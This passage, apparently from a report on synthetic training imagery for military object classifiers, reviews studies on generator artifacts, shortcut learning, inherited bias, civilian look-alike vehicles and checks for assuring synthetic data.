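| Stable Diffusion 3.0 | 2024 | 39.4% | 92.6% | 11.0% |
| Flux-dev | 2024 | 19.3% | 95.5% | 6.5% |
| Lumina 2.0 | 2025 | 24.7% | 93.3% | 6.1% |
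| Qwen-Image | 2025 | 9.9% | 97.9% | 3.1% |

Accuracy generally fell as the generators became newer, but Stable Diffusion XL, from 2023, gave 30.5%, which is worse than its 2024 successor. The fast versions that need only four denoising steps gave between 10% and 16%. Models that scored higher on benchmarks of how well a picture matches its prompt tended to make worse training sets. The classifier trained on Qwen-Image pictures correctly labelled 98% of new Qwen-Image pictures and 10% of photographs. It had learned its training set well, so its poor accuracy on photographs came from what that set contained.

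To find out what was wrong, the team trained further classifiers. They trained some on depth maps, which estimate how far each pixel lies from the camera and so keep shapes but discard colour and texture. They also used a BagNet, a network that sees only patches of 9 × 9 pixels and so cannot use overall shape. The deficit relative to real training images was much smaller with depth maps than with patches. When the team filtered the images, the deficit was also larger on fine detail than on coarse detail. The generators had reproduced the objects' shapes fairly well but their textures badly.

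The team also replaced the class names with two- or three-sentence descriptions that a language model had written from the real photographs. Accuracy rose, mostly because structure and coarse detail improved, while texture and fine detail barely did. Better prompts therefore leave most of the artifact problem unsolved, and writing prompts of this quality requires real photographs.

The other fault was a lack of variety, which the team measured with density and coverage. Both start by converting every image to a list of numbers, here with the image half of CLIP, a network trained to match pictures with captions. Similar images then lie close together. Around each of N real images, draw a neighbourhood that reaches as far as its k-th nearest real image. For M generated images,

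density = (1/kM) × (the sum, over all generated images, of the number of real neighbourhoods each one falls in)

coverage = (number of real images with at least one generated image in their neighbourhood) / N

Suppose there are ten real photographs of a launcher, k is 2, and all 100 generated images fall inside the neighbourhoods of the same three photographs. Density is 300/(2 × 100) = 1.5, which is high, because each picture looks much like some real one. Coverage is 3/10, because seven photographs have no generated counterpart. (The numbers are invented.)

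In the study, accuracy on real photographs rose as coverage rose and density fell. Many of the poor generators had high density and low coverage, so they kept producing near-copies of a few typical views, often with the object centred against a blurred or plain background. Others, such as Stable Diffusion XL, scored low on both, which suggests that their images generally drifted away from real ones. Classifiers trained on real photographs did well on most of the generated pictures, as expected if each picture is plausible but the set is too narrow. TNO found something similar with rendered vehicles, where every reduction in variety lowered the score on photographs.

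These figures are a poor guide to how military models will perform. They come from colour photographs of everyday objects, and the team did not adapt the generators to the classes, whereas TNO tuned its diffusion model on photographs of each vehicle type and mixed the output with real images. The direction of the trend matters more than the figures, because a procurement officer who judges a generator by how convincing its images look may choose one that produces a worse training set.

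Another test in the same study shows how much of the damage comes from the autoencoder alone. The team passed the real ImageNet photographs through a diffusion model's encoder and decoder, with no generation in between, then trained a classifier on the result and tested it on untouched photographs. They repeated this once with only coarse detail and once with only fine detail.

| Training photographs | All detail | Coarse detail only | Fine detail only |
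|---|---|---|---|
| Untouched | 73.0% | 64.5% | 51.6% |
| Through the Stable Diffusion 1.5 autoencoder | 70.5% | 63.1% | 37.6% |
| Through the Stable Diffusion XL autoencoder | 69.7% | 62.8% | 37.1% |
| Through the Flux autoencoder | 70.6% | 63.4% | 37.7% |

Compression lowers accuracy on fine detail by about 14 points, but overall accuracy falls by only 2 or 3 because the classifier can use coarse detail instead. For Stable Diffusion 1.5, compression accounts for 2.5 points of a total deficit of 27.5, so most of the loss in the main experiment came from the pictures' content and variety. However, all 200 classes went through the same autoencoder, so its artifacts could not help the classifier tell one class from another.

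### When the source of an image predicts its class

A shortcut is a cue that predicts the label in the training set but not in deployment. Researchers often study shortcuts by planting them in the data. In *Preventing Shortcut Learning in Medical Image Analysis through Intermediate Layer Knowledge Distillation* (2025), the planted cues include weak random noise added across the whole image to imitate differences between scanners. The noise is associated with one diagnosis in the training images but appears equally often with both in the test images, so a classifier that relies on it loses accuracy on the test.

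Synthetic imagery can unintentionally teach a classifier a shortcut. Suppose a developer has thousands of photographs of trucks but none of a rare missile launcher, and fills the launcher class with renderings. In the training set, "looks rendered" predicts "launcher" perfectly. Launchers in the field look real, so a classifier that relies on this cue labels them trucks. SOCOM could end up with this mix of real and synthetic classes because it has little or no real data for some objects.

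The closest controlled experiments come from class-incremental learning, in which a network learns a few classes at a time and its developers are not allowed to keep the old images. Some researchers replace those images with generated ones, so the network trains on synthetic images of the old classes and real images of the newest. In *DiffClass*, Meng, Zhang and colleagues (2024) trained a network this way on four successive groups of five ImageNet classes, using Stable Diffusion 1.5 to generate the old images. Its accuracy on real test photographs was 89% for the newest group and between 48% and 51% for the three older ones. A network that had real images throughout scored between 80% and 86% on the older groups and 81% on the newest. Most of the misclassified photographs from older groups were labeled as classes from the newest group. The launcher's case is worse, because each older group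 in this experiment had real images in its own round of training.

*Breaking the Synthetic-Real Domain Shortcut* (2026) contains a proof that shows when the shortcut wins. In a simplified version, describe each image by two numbers. One measures shape, and is +s for launchers and −s for trucks. The other measures source, and is +a for synthetic images and −a for real ones. The training set then looks like this:

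launchers: (s, a)

trucks: (−s, −a)

A linear classifier multiplies each number by a weight and adds the results, and a positive score means "launcher". Training from zero moves the weights in the direction (s, a), because that direction raises the score of every launcher and lowers that of every truck. A real launcher has the values (s, −a), and its score is

s × s + a × (−a) = s² − a²

If the source cue is stronger than the shape cue (a > s), a real launcher gets a negative score and is classified as a truck. With s = 1 and a = 2, synthetic launchers score +5, real launchers −3 and real trucks −5. The classifier therefore makes no errors on its training set, new renderings of launchers or photographs of trucks, but it misses every real launcher. Only photographs of real launchers would reveal the fault.

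Deep networks are not linear, but the same paper's experiments matched the prediction. The researchers divided CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, into ten groups and generated images of the old classes with Qwen-Image. The network classified real photographs well when choosing only among the classes of one group, so it had learned the differences between objects. When choosing among all the classes, it assigned most real photographs of old classes to the newest group. Accuracy averaged 33% over the ten rounds, against 70% for a network trained on all the real images at once. Splitting the old classes between two generators raised accuracy only to about 39%, because images from both still looked different from photographs.

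### Breaking the link

Adding synthetic trucks can help, but the proportions of real and synthetic images matter. If the developer keeps the real trucks and adds rendered ones, the classifier has to use shape to separate rendered launchers from rendered trucks. However, every real-looking training image is still a truck, so a network can label anything that looks real a truck, judge the rest by shape, and make no training errors. This may be why the 33% baseline did so badly, since its training data seem to have included generated images of the newest classes.

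*From Fake to Real* (Qraitem, Saenko and Plummer, 2023) proves a related result for real training sets that are skewed. If most photographs of waterbirds show water and most photographs of landbirds show land, a developer might add generated landbirds on water to even out the numbers. Then "real, on water" predicts a waterbird and "generated, on water" predicts a landbird. The theorem states that adding synthetic images cannot remove every such link, because the real images stay as skewed as before.

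The link between simulated imagery and a particular class disappears if every class has the same share of real images. For a launcher without photographs that share is zero, so the real truck images must be left out too, and the information in them is lost. In their radar experiments, Camus and colleagues trained on only simulated images for all ten vehicle classes, so nothing in the training set tied simulation to any one vehicle. The remaining errors came from inaccuracies in the simulated hulls.

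If the launcher images are generated, a developer could pass the truck photographs through the generator's encoder and decoder so that both classes carry the same decoder marks. Adamkiewicz and colleagues' test suggests that this lowers performance by 2 or 3 points on untouched photographs. It would equalise only the autoencoder's marks, so a classifier could still pick out the launchers by their plain backgrounds or typical poses. Neither Adamkiewicz and colleagues nor Li and colleagues tried it on a training set with this confound.

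Other remedies act on the network's internal features. The 2026 class-incremental method compares real and generated images of the newest classes, for which it has both, and finds the few directions in which the two differ most. It then shrinks the features of every image, including those of old classes, by 80% along those directions. Together with two smaller steps, this raised accuracy from 33% to 70%. Deleting the directions entirely gave only 57%, because they also hold some information about the objects. The correction also cut the distance between real and generated images by about half for classes that were not used to compute it.

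For the launcher, the method would measure how generated trucks differ from real trucks and suppress that difference in all images. It assumes that the generator produces the same artifacts in every class. This is plausible for a decoder, which processes every image the same way, but much less plausible for a radar simulator, whose errors depend on the vehicle.

Meng and colleagues used domain-adversarial training and also generated extra images of the newest classes. Without such images, source and class are perfectly confounded in the training set, so a method that removes information about the source also removes information about the class.

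Qraitem and colleagues train first on a balanced synthetic set and then on the skewed real set, so the network never sees both sources in one stage. On a set of dogs and birds with skewed backgrounds, accuracy on the worst-recognised combination of animal and background was 31% with real images alone, 49% and 60% with two ways of mixing in synthetic images, and 73% with the two-stage method. Reversing the order gave 60%, which fits the West Point results on training order. The method needs some real images of every class. If all the real images are trucks, the second stage rewards the network for labelling every image "truck".

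### Studies in which synthetic images help

In other experiments, however, synthetic images of a rare class clearly improved accuracy on real ones. *Synthetic Examples Improve Generalization for Rare Classes* (Beery, Liu and colleagues, 2019) describes the experiment closest to the launcher case, which classified animals in pictures from automatic wildlife cameras. The 13,553 real training images included 44 deer and plenty of examples of other species. Adding 120 rendered deer cut the error on real deer at new camera sites by 28%, and adding 100,000 cut it by 39%. The best mixture, half rendered deer and half cut-outs of the 44 real deer pasted onto empty scenes, reduced the error from about 78% to 36%.

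The network did learn to tell real deer from rendered ones, which formed almost separate clusters in its features. It still recognised more real deer than before, perhaps because a deer's outline differs greatly from an opossum's, so s is large in the notation above. Many missile launchers sit on a truck chassis, which makes s small and the shortcut more dangerous. The 44 real deer also mattered, because a network that labelled no real image a deer would have misclassified them. With 1.4 million rendered deer, the network began to label other animals as deer, and the average error on the other species rose by 13%.

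*Image-to-Image Translation of Synthetic Samples for Rare Classes* (Lanzini and Beery, 2021) reports a further large drop in error on a rare species from restyling the renderings to match the low-level look of real camera images. Restyling reduces a rather than raising s.

Generated images can also improve a classifier's accuracy. *Synthetic Image Oversampling for Rare-Class Representation Learning in Deep Facial Phenotyping* (2026) reports that synthetic images of rare classes helped a model recognise medical conditions from photographs of faces. Its accuracy on 558 real photographs rose from 68.8% to 74.3%, and its average accuracy per class rose from 64.0% to 69.4%. Each figure is the average of three training runs with a spread of 1 or 2 points, so the gain is unlikely to be chance.

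The gains become unreliable when a class has few real images. *When Generative Augmentation Hurts* (2026) compares a GAN with a tuned Stable Diffusion model on rare classes. The GAN's images made the classifier more biased against the rarest classes, and the paper places the threshold for this effect somewhere between 20 and 50 real images per class. *Limitations of Synthetic Data Generation in Specialized Data-Scarce Domains* (2026) suggests that gains are weak in fields such as weld inspection because generated images tend to be simple, typical examples, which teach a classifier little about hard cases near the boundary between classes.

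*Do Synthetic Brain MRIs Reliably Improve Tumour Classification?* (2026) warns that a classifier can learn signals of an image's source instead of features of the tumour, and that this risk grows with the share of synthetic images. In *Fine-resolution land-use segmentation and synthetic image-label augmentation in the Kathmandu Valley* (2026), half of the training images were synthetic. The generator drew rivers as wide, broken shapes, which is an error in content rather than a pixel artifact. The model trained on these images was worse at finding real rivers than one trained only on real images.

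Selecting among the synthetic images can recover some of the benefit. In *On the Difficulty of Learning a Meta-network for Training Data Selection*, Du, Zhao and Li (2026) trained a small network to weight each synthetic image by whether learning from it also reduced the error on a validation set. This beat training without selection by an average of 5.49 points across four benchmarks, although a simpler version of the method gave no gain. The weights depend on the validation images, so if a launcher appears there only in renderings, the classifier would still be able to use rendering artifacts as a cue for it.

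## Bias and omissions inherited from generators and simulators

A set of synthetic images can be free of artifacts and still misrepresent the world by showing things too often, too rarely, or not at all. For example, if every rendered T-72 stands on dry grass with its turret facing forward, a classifier trained on those images may not recognize a T-72 in snow with its turret turned. An inherited bias is a skew or omission in the generator or simulator that reappears in the trained model.

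Inherited bias can be found only by comparing the whole image set with the conditions of use, whereas an inspector can find artifacts by looking at images one at a time. Researchers often measure this bias as ρ, the fraction of a class's images that also show a feature it usually appears with, such as grass in images of tanks. In a hypothetical case where ρ is 90% in the training photographs, the generator has reproduced the skew if ρ is also 90% in its images, amplified it if ρ is 97%, and reduced it if ρ is 80%. Even a generator that matches its training photographs exactly is biased for military use if those photographs are unlike the theatre of war.

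### How generators pass on a skew

A generative model learns to imitate its training images, including their proportions. In *Diffusing DeBias*, Ciranni, Pastore and colleagues (2025) trained diffusion models on deliberately skewed image sets. In one set, 95% of the birds appear in front of their usual background, water for waterbirds and land for landbirds. The generated images mostly showed the usual pairing.

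The settings used to generate images can change the skew without any retraining. Most diffusion models use guidance, which makes a picture fit its class or prompt more closely. At each denoising step the model estimates how to change the picture so that it looks like the class, and how to change it so that it looks like images in general. It then exaggerates the difference:

guided change = (1 + w) × (change towards the class) − w × (change towards images in general)

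Here w is the strength of the guidance. If sampling followed this formula exactly, the probability of generating an image x would be proportional to

p(x | class)^(1+w) / p(x)^w

Suppose 10% of the T-72 photographs show snow, against 30% of the photographs of all vehicles, and nothing else varies. With guidance strength w = 1, snow gets a weight of 0.1²/0.3 = 0.033 and no snow gets 0.9²/0.7 = 1.157, so only 2.8% of the generated T-72s stand in snow. With w = 3, the share falls to 0.2%. These numbers are invented, and real sampling follows the formula only roughly. If T-72s appeared in snow more often than other vehicles, guidance would raise the share instead. Guidance exaggerates whatever sets a class apart in the photographs, including accidental differences that a classifier can use as shortcuts.

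Roos, Iakovleva and colleagues (2025), in *How I Met Your Bias*, found this pattern in experiments on portraits and coloured digits. With weak guidance, the generated images had a lower ρ than the training set, and with strong guidance a higher one. When they asked Stable Diffusion for a portrait photo of a lawyer, the share of images showing a man ranged from 94.9% to 98.7% depending on the number of denoising steps, so the share of women varied about fourfold. The picture-quality score levelled off early while ρ kept rising, so a developer who chose the number of steps by picture quality would have had no warning of the rise.

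Prompts are another source of skew. Roos and colleagues cite earlier work in which much of Stable Diffusion's apparent amplification of gender stereotypes came from testing the model with short prompts when it had been trained on detailed captions. Some amplification remained after the researchers allowed for this. Prompt writers can also introduce skew directly. In the pet-breed benchmark from *When Generative Augmentation Hurts*, one of the four prompt templates for Stable Diffusion asked for a plain background, so about a quarter of the prompts left out any realistic setting.

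### What happens to the classifier

That benchmark shows how a generator's omissions can reach a classifier. The researchers took 37 breeds of cat and dog, cut three of them to 20 training photographs each and five to 50, and left the rest with about 155. They then added 500 images for each rare breed and measured the gap in accuracy between common and rare breeds on real photographs. The figures are averages over three training runs:

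| Images added for each rare breed | Accuracy on rare breeds | Accuracy on common breeds | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 81.0% | 93.8% | 12.8 |
| 500 altered copies of the photographs (flipped, rotated, recoloured or blurred) | 79.1% | 93.9% | 14.8 |
| 500 from a GAN | 77.8% | 93.3% | 15.4 |
| 250 from the GAN and 250 from Stable Diffusion | 80.7% | 93.7% | 12.9 |
| 500 from Stable Diffusion, tuned on the breed | 82.7% | 93.8% | 11.1 |

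For the breeds with 20 photographs, the GAN's images formed two or three tight clusters in the classifier's internal features, away from the real images. The GAN had left out most of each breed's variety. Altered copies of the same few photographs did almost as much harm, so part of the damage may come from filling a class with near-repeats, whatever their source.

The tuned diffusion model narrowed the gap by a modest 1.7 points, or 13%, and the improvement varied so much between runs that it could be chance. The evidence that the GAN made things worse is stronger, although there were only three runs and the benchmark covers only pets.

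A larger study found no general tendency in either direction. Chen, Hirota and colleagues (2024), in *Would Deep Generative Models Amplify Bias in Future Models?*, replaced 20% to 100% of about 2.8 million captioned web photographs with images Stable Diffusion generated from the same captions. They trained a model to match images with text and compared its behaviour across gender, age, ethnicity and skin tone. Half of the results showed no clear trend. As the share of generated images grew, the gap between age groups in finding the right image widened steadily, while the gap between men and women narrowed.

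Chen and colleagues suggest two reasons why training on generated images did not consistently worsen bias. The original photographs were already heavily skewed, so a generator with similar skews changed little. Stable Diffusion also often blurred faces, which hid people's gender and age from the model. Developers should not rely on this blurring to limit bias, because a better generator would draw the faces clearly. Similarly, a generator that drew military vehicles too vaguely to show their nationality would remove a skew only by removing information.

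### Training again on generated images

Amplification is a greater concern when developers train a new generator on the output of an old one. He, Xiang and colleagues (2026), in *AI-generated data contamination erodes pathological variability and diagnostic reliability*, trained successive generators this way on chest X-rays. Each new generator started from the same pre-trained model and learned only from its predecessor's images. By the fourth generation, the share of male patients had risen from 53% to 70%, and ages had narrowed towards about 60. Signs of pneumonia had become rare, while common findings such as an enlarged heart remained. Generating more images at each round did not help. Mixing in real X-rays, at between 25% and 75% of the training set, countered the drift, and larger shares were more effective.

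According to the theory summarised in *When Sample Selection Bias Precipitates Model Collapse* (2026), variety shrinks and rare cases disappear if developers replace the training set with generated images at every round. Training stays stable if they instead keep the real images and add each round's output to them. But stable training preserves only what the first real set contained, so a vehicle variant missing from it stays missing.

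Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2024), in *Will the Inclusion of Generated Data Amplify Bias Across Generations*, got mixed results when they repeatedly added generated images to the original ones. On coloured digits, a skew in the starting colours did not grow significantly over ten rounds. On a set of small photographs, classifiers that started from pre-trained weights lost accuracy and treated subgroups less equally as the rounds went on. Those trained from scratch mostly came to treat subgroups more equally, though some lost accuracy. In a smaller experiment with Stable Diffusion, on objects that usually appear with a particular background, the classifiers came to rely less on the background.

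The test on small photographs is weak evidence about current generators because its GAN images differed so much from real ones. Their Fréchet inception distance, which measures how far a generated set is from a real one, was above 200 in every round, compared with 23 for the first generation of X-rays. Scores on different data are only roughly comparable, but this difference is large.

If defence developers collect photographs from the web, as TNO did for its vehicle detectors, some of the pictures of tanks they find may be generated, and they could accidentally train a generator partly on generated images. Recording where each image came from would reduce this risk.

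### Assumptions built into a simulator

A simulator's omissions come from its makers' choices. If they use one 3D model for each type of vehicle and show only clean, intact hulls, they leave out differences in side skirts, fuel drums and turret positions, as well as mud, camouflage nets and battle damage.

In their 2026 study of the Salsa radar simulator, Camus and colleagues measured the effect of one simulation choice, the ground under the vehicle. Radar waves bounce between a vehicle and the ground beside it before they return to the antenna, so the same tank gives a different pattern of bright points on tarmac than on rough soil. The team simulated ten vehicles from three heights and at every half degree of rotation, producing 21,600 images. They then made 30 variants of each image with different ground shapes and materials, 648,000 in all, in less than four hours on one graphics card.

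To isolate the effect of the ground's shape, they trained separate classifiers on different grounds and tested them all on the real MSTAR images:

| Ground in the simulated training images | Accuracy on real images |
|---|---|
| No echoes between vehicle and ground | 77.9% |
| Perfectly flat | 79.4% |
| Gently undulating | 82.3% |
| Smooth, like tarmac | 84.5% |
| Moderately rough bare soil | 86.4% |
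| Nine rough grounds mixed | 86.5% |

The other six rough grounds gave between 83.4% and 85.9%. Changing the ground's material, from dry to very wet soil, made little difference.

A developer who picked the gently undulating ground would have lost about 4 points compared with one who picked bare soil, and neither would have known which choice was better without real test images. The tarmac-like surface and the gently undulating one have the same average slope, yet their scores differ by 2 points. Mixing all nine grounds removed the need to guess, but it only matched the best single ground.

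The real images cannot be used to test whether mixing helps when the ground changes, because as far as the researchers know, the MSTAR vehicles all stood on the same field. The researchers therefore simulated the 3,203 test images on each of the nine kinds of ground and disturbed the pixels to make the test harder. Classifiers trained on one kind of ground averaged 93.0% on that kind and about 3.7 points less on the others. The classifier trained on the mixture averaged 93.6% across all nine.

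This second comparison is better evidence that ignoring variation hurts performance, but Salsa produced both the training and the test images, so a flaw in Salsa could affect both and go undetected. The mixed classifier had also trained on all nine kinds of ground in the test, so its score doesn't measure how well it would perform on snow or rubble.

The study still used a single 3D model for each vehicle. Camus and colleagues plan to rotate turrets, add and remove fuel tanks, vary the vehicles' surface materials and place trees and bushes nearby. Leaving out these variations may hurt performance more than the ground did. In their 2022 experiment with real images, a network trained on one T-72 variant lost 21 points on the others.

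### Civilian look-alikes

The most serious omission from synthetic training imagery is civilian objects that resemble targets. Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions (1977) requires the parties to a conflict to distinguish at all times between civilian objects and military objectives, and to attack only the latter. Those who plan or decide on an attack must do everything feasible to verify that the target is a military objective. The duty to distinguish is also customary law, so it binds states that have not joined the treaty, such as the United States. States consider this duty, among other rules, in their legal reviews of new weapons.

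If a model mistakes a T-72 for a T-62, the label is wrong, but an enemy tank is a lawful target under either name. If it mistakes a grain lorry for a missile launcher, the error concerns the very distinction that the law requires. A classifier trained only on military vehicles cannot make that distinction, because it has no label for the lorry. It typically computes a raw score z for each class and converts the scores into shares that add up to 1:

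share of class k = e^(z_k) / (sum of e^(z_j) over all classes j)

In an invented example, a model's classes are launcher, tank and armoured carrier, and it gives a grain lorry with a launcher-like chassis raw scores of 3, 0 and 0. The launcher's softmax share is 20.1/(20.1 + 1 + 1) = 91%. If the developer had included a class for civilian lorries and the model gave it a raw score of 5, the launcher's share would be 20.1/170.5 = 12%. The 91% means only that the lorry looks more like a launcher than like a tank or armoured carrier, but an analyst could easily read it as confidence that the object is a launcher.

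Detectors can also reject a region as background, which helps if the training images include civilian vehicles without bounding boxes. A detector trained only on images of targets in empty fields has not been trained to reject lorries.

A test set with the same omission, such as MSTAR, will not reveal the fault. Camus and colleagues write that training sets should cover "potential confusing objects". Mital and colleagues could find and reduce their detector's confusion of a civilian SUV with a BTR-70 because their eight vehicle types included the SUV.

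Pictures of look-alikes cannot resolve every case. Under the Protocol, an object can become a military objective through its use, and a lorry full of ammunition may look exactly like one full of grain. In the learning-theory bound, λ is large because no classifier can label both correctly from the image alone. The model can at best report a lorry, and people then have to establish its use from other intelligence.

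### Adding missing cases on purpose

Developers can reply that omissions are a reason to use synthetic images, because a script can render every combination of lorry, launcher and season, which would be impossible to photograph in full.

Basu, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Harnessing Diffusion-Generated Synthetic Images for Fair Image Classification*, provide good evidence for this. They made three sets of photographs so skewed that 99.9% of the images showed the usual pairing, then used Stable Diffusion to generate equal numbers of images for every combination, including the rare ones. They trained a classifier on the generated images and retrained only its last layer on the real ones. In the tuned version, they first grouped similar photographs and adapted the generator to each group. The table gives accuracy on the worst-recognised combination in each set:

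| Training method | Birds and backgrounds | Hair colour and gender | Gender and age |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skewed photographs only | 29.0% | 31.7% | 31.0% |
| Skewed photographs, with training focused on the worst combination | 23.5% | 27.2% | 30.5% |
| Balanced images from standard Stable Diffusion, then photographs | 69.9% | 77.1% | 67.8% |
| Balanced images from tuned Stable Diffusion, then photographs | 84.2% | 81.8% | 60.5% |

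When the skew was milder, focusing training on the worst-performing combination did better than any set of generated images, for example 91.4% against 89.3% on the bird images. Synthetic images helped most when there were almost no real examples of the rare combination, which is the usual problem in military settings.

To make images of a combination that was nearly absent from the photographs, the team tuned the generator on a common combination and changed the prompt. For example, they made blond men with a generator tuned on blond women. A developer could similarly try to put a T-72 in snow with a generator tuned on T-72s in summer. This does not always work. When the team prompted standard Stable Diffusion for waterbirds on land, the images often showed water anyway. On the set of faces labelled by gender and age, many of the images for rare combinations were irrelevant or unlike the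 real photographs, and the tuned generators did worse than the standard one. Someone therefore has to check that the added cases appear in the images.

Balancing also introduces a skew. If half the training images show launchers and half show civilian lorries, the classifier learns that the two are equally common. Suppose, using invented numbers, that it gives a vehicle a 90% probability of being a launcher, or odds of 9 to 1, and that this would be correct if the two were equally common. If the area of operations has 1,000 lorries for every launcher, the odds become 9 to 1,000, a probability of about 0.9%. Developers can correct the scores in this way if they have a reasonable estimate of the real proportions.

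The larger limit is that developers can add only cases they know about. Camus and colleagues could vary the ground because everyone knows that ground varies, and published soil measurements gave them a realistic range. In 2024, Russian crews in Ukraine began covering some tanks with large metal sheds to protect them from drones. The sheds hid the turret and much of the hull, and a developer working from earlier reference photographs would have had no reason to render such a vehicle. Once the first pictures appeared, developers could use synthetic imagery to add it quickly from every angle. They also need to know about civilian look-alikes, and that knowledge is often local, such as which farm vehicles people in a region use and how they load them.

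Ciranni and colleagues used the generator's bias to find cases that nobody has listed. They trained a classifier only on images from a diffusion model that had learned the usual pairings, then ran it on the real photographs. The photographs it got badly wrong were likely to be exceptions, so the team gave them more weight when training the final classifier. On the birds, this raised accuracy on the worst-recognised combination from 62.6% to 90.8%, compared with 91.4% for an established method that was given the combinations in advance. The method works only if the real photographs contain at least a few of the exceptions, so it cannot find a variant that is missing from them.

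## Checks on the synthetic images themselves

Artifacts, skews and omissions are in synthetic images before anyone trains a model on them, so some developers first ask for evidence about the images, a step known as data assurance. *Evaluating Synthetic Data's Effectiveness* (2025), a white paper by the defence supplier Thales UK and the AI company Faculty, released in March 2026, argues that a model trained on synthetic data cannot be assured unless the data is assured first. According to an accompanying Thales article, *Why Defence AI needs synthetic data you can measure, not just generate*, the question is whether the data is good enough for one use, under stated conditions, with one class of model.

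A model that does well on enough real test images is fit for use, whatever it was trained on. Where there are too few real images for such a test, assurance has to rely partly on evidence about the synthetic images. The checks that provide this evidence compare synthetic images with real ones, so they help least with a target that no sensor has recorded.

*Landscape of AI safety concerns* (Schnitzer, Kilian and colleagues, 2024) shows where such evidence fits in safety engineering. Its method, illustrated with a driverless regional train, starts from a list of AI-specific concerns, including problems with synthetic data, and breaks each into requirements that an assessor can judge true or false. Data checks rarely give such clear answers, and Thales warns that its own will almost never produce a plain yes. *A-BDD* (2024), which covers driving images with artificially added bad weather and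 lighting, proposes three kinds of evidence: that the images look right to people, that they look right to algorithms, and that training on them improves results on real images. The first is the weakest, since Adamkiewicz and colleagues found that newer generators tended to make worse training sets.

### Image statistics

Thales worked with sonar images that show either a cylinder or only clutter, such as debris on the seabed. It had 1,268 real images of clutter and 28 of cylinders. The synthetic set had 1,248 of each, rendered from scenes modelled in Blender and then restyled with a GAN. GANs of this kind are known to sometimes repeat a texture like tiles, sharpen edges too much, or copy coarse patterns and miss fine detail. The team chose statistics that would expose these faults.

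The spectral centroid is the average spatial frequency in an image, weighted by the strength A(f) of each frequency f:

centroid = Σ f · A(f) / Σ A(f)

Noise and fine detail raise an image's spectral centroid, and smooth areas lower it. The real sonar images had a much higher centroid than the synthetic ones, for both cylinders and clutter. Convolutional networks respond strongly to frequency, so the team expected a network to respond very differently to the two sources.

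The grey-level co-occurrence matrix records how often a pixel of brightness i has a neighbour of brightness j at a fixed distance and angle. If p(i, j) is the share of pixel pairs with those values, one common summary is

homogeneity = Σ p(i, j) / (1 + (i − j)²)

which is high when neighbours are alike. Thales found more consistency across the synthetic images than across the real ones. That could mean tiling, but it could also mean too little noise or too little clutter in the scenes, and the statistic cannot separate these explanations.

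A synthetic set that passes such a check matches the real set in one property but may still be wrong in every other. Thales suggests adding high-frequency detail or random pixel noise to bring its two sets closer, but noise would raise the centroid without making the echo from a cylinder any more accurate.

Other metrics compare whole sets at once. The best known is the Fréchet inception distance (FID), but a set can have a low FID and still be too narrow. Nam, Yeo and Kim (2026), in *Training-Free Metrics for Synthetic Object Detection Data*, scored 20 candidate training sets of aerial frames with 16 such metrics. One candidate came from the same footage as the real reference images but covered only a narrow slice of it. Three came from other footage and had a balanced mix of scenes. FID gave the narrow set a better average rank (6.5) than the best of the balanced sets (12.5), so matching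 the reference footage counted for more than having a balanced mix of scenes.

The team, at the South Korean company GenGenAI, proposes comparing only images with similar numbers and sizes of objects, then adding a penalty if the two sets contain these types of image in different proportions. On two public benchmarks, the resulting ranking had rank correlations of 0.98 and 0.96 with the scores of trained detectors, against 0.91 and 0.89 for FID. Nearly all the candidates in that test came from one generator at different settings, so the result is more relevant to tuning a generator than to choosing one. Marian, Kang and Buddery (2026) compared six generators on three datasets in *Do Generative Metrics Predict YOLO Performance?* Once they allowed for the amount of synthetic data added, no single metric, including density and coverage, consistently predicted detector performance.

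### A classifier that tells real from synthetic

A developer can also train a network to classify images as real or synthetic. If it does no better than chance, that network cannot distinguish the two sets. Its error rate gives an estimate of the divergence d in Ben-David and colleagues' bound.

Blanford and Williams, in *Understanding Model Fidelity for Training Synthetic Aperture Sonar Image Classifiers*, tried this under unusually tight control. They recorded plastic spheres in a laboratory with a sonar that works in air, simulated the same scenes, and trained 14 tiny networks to separate recordings from simulations. They turned each network's area under the curve (AUC), the probability that it scores a random image from one source above a random image from the other, into a fidelity score:

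α = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p), with p = AUC

An AUC of 0.5 means guessing and gives α = 1. An AUC of 0.9 gives 0.47, and a perfect classifier gives 0.

The networks separated real from simulated spheres almost perfectly. Blanford and Williams then put the same real background behind both kinds of sphere, and α rose for most networks although the simulated spheres had not changed. They infer that cruder simulation may be enough in complex scenes. But the difference may only be harder for a tiny network to find in a busier picture, and a larger network might still find and use it. *SDQM* (Zenith, Zumbrun and colleagues, 2025), a project with the US Air Force Research Laboratory, addresses this by recording the size of the separating network as well as its accuracy, because a complex enough network can separate any two sets.

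Comparing the pooled synthetic images with real ones does not test whether the labels are correct. If a generator drew perfect T-62s for the prompt "T-72" and perfect T-72s for "T-62", the pooled images would match the real ones, but the classifier would learn the two names swapped. Running the comparison separately for each class would catch this, but only for classes with real images. The comparison also covers only the conditions shown in the real images.

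### Embedding maps

A network's second-to-last layer turns each image into a list of numbers, called an embedding, which the last layer uses to make the final decision. Thales made a two-dimensional plot of the embeddings of a model trained on real and synthetic sonar images, using UMAP, a method that tries to keep similar items close together. The training images fell into four groups: real cylinders, real clutter, synthetic cylinders and synthetic clutter. In images not used for training, synthetic cylinders were separate from synthetic clutter, but real cylinders and real clutter were mixed together. The model had learned to tell real images from synthetic ones, but its ability to tell cylinders from clutter did not carry over to new real images.

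Real and rendered images often form separate groups on the map, but a model can still work well when they do. TNO's vehicle detector and Beery and colleagues' deer classifier both separated the two and still did well on real images. It is more useful to check whether real targets are separate from real clutter. Overlap between real and rendered images is weak evidence of quality, because reducing the data to two dimensions can hide differences, and a network that had learned nothing would also mix everything together.

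Zenith and colleagues' results show why a comparison of real and synthetic images needs a baseline comparing real images with each other. They used MAUVE, which gives a score near 1 when two sets overlap closely and near 0 when they barely overlap. For satellite images of aircraft, two sets of real images scored 0.61 against each other, and real against synthetic scored 0.01. For overhead video of vehicles, two sets of real images scored only 0.008, so the score of 0.004 for real against synthetic does not by itself show that the synthetic images are poor. These scores come from one embedding network, and other networks gave different scores for the same images.

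### Training and testing on each kind of data

The most informative check is to train models on real images, synthetic images and mixtures, then test each model on both real and synthetic images. Training on synthetic images and testing on real ones measures usefulness most directly, and Camus and colleagues use that score to compare their two radar simulators. Zenith and colleagues found that a shortened version of this test was the best single predictor of detector performance. They trained a small detector on the synthetic set for only ten passes, then measured how much this reduced its uncertainty about the labels of real images. Combined with other measures, the result had a correlation of 0.87 with detector scores, and the whole calculation took about six minutes instead of more than 11 hours. Like the full test, the shortened version needs labelled real images.

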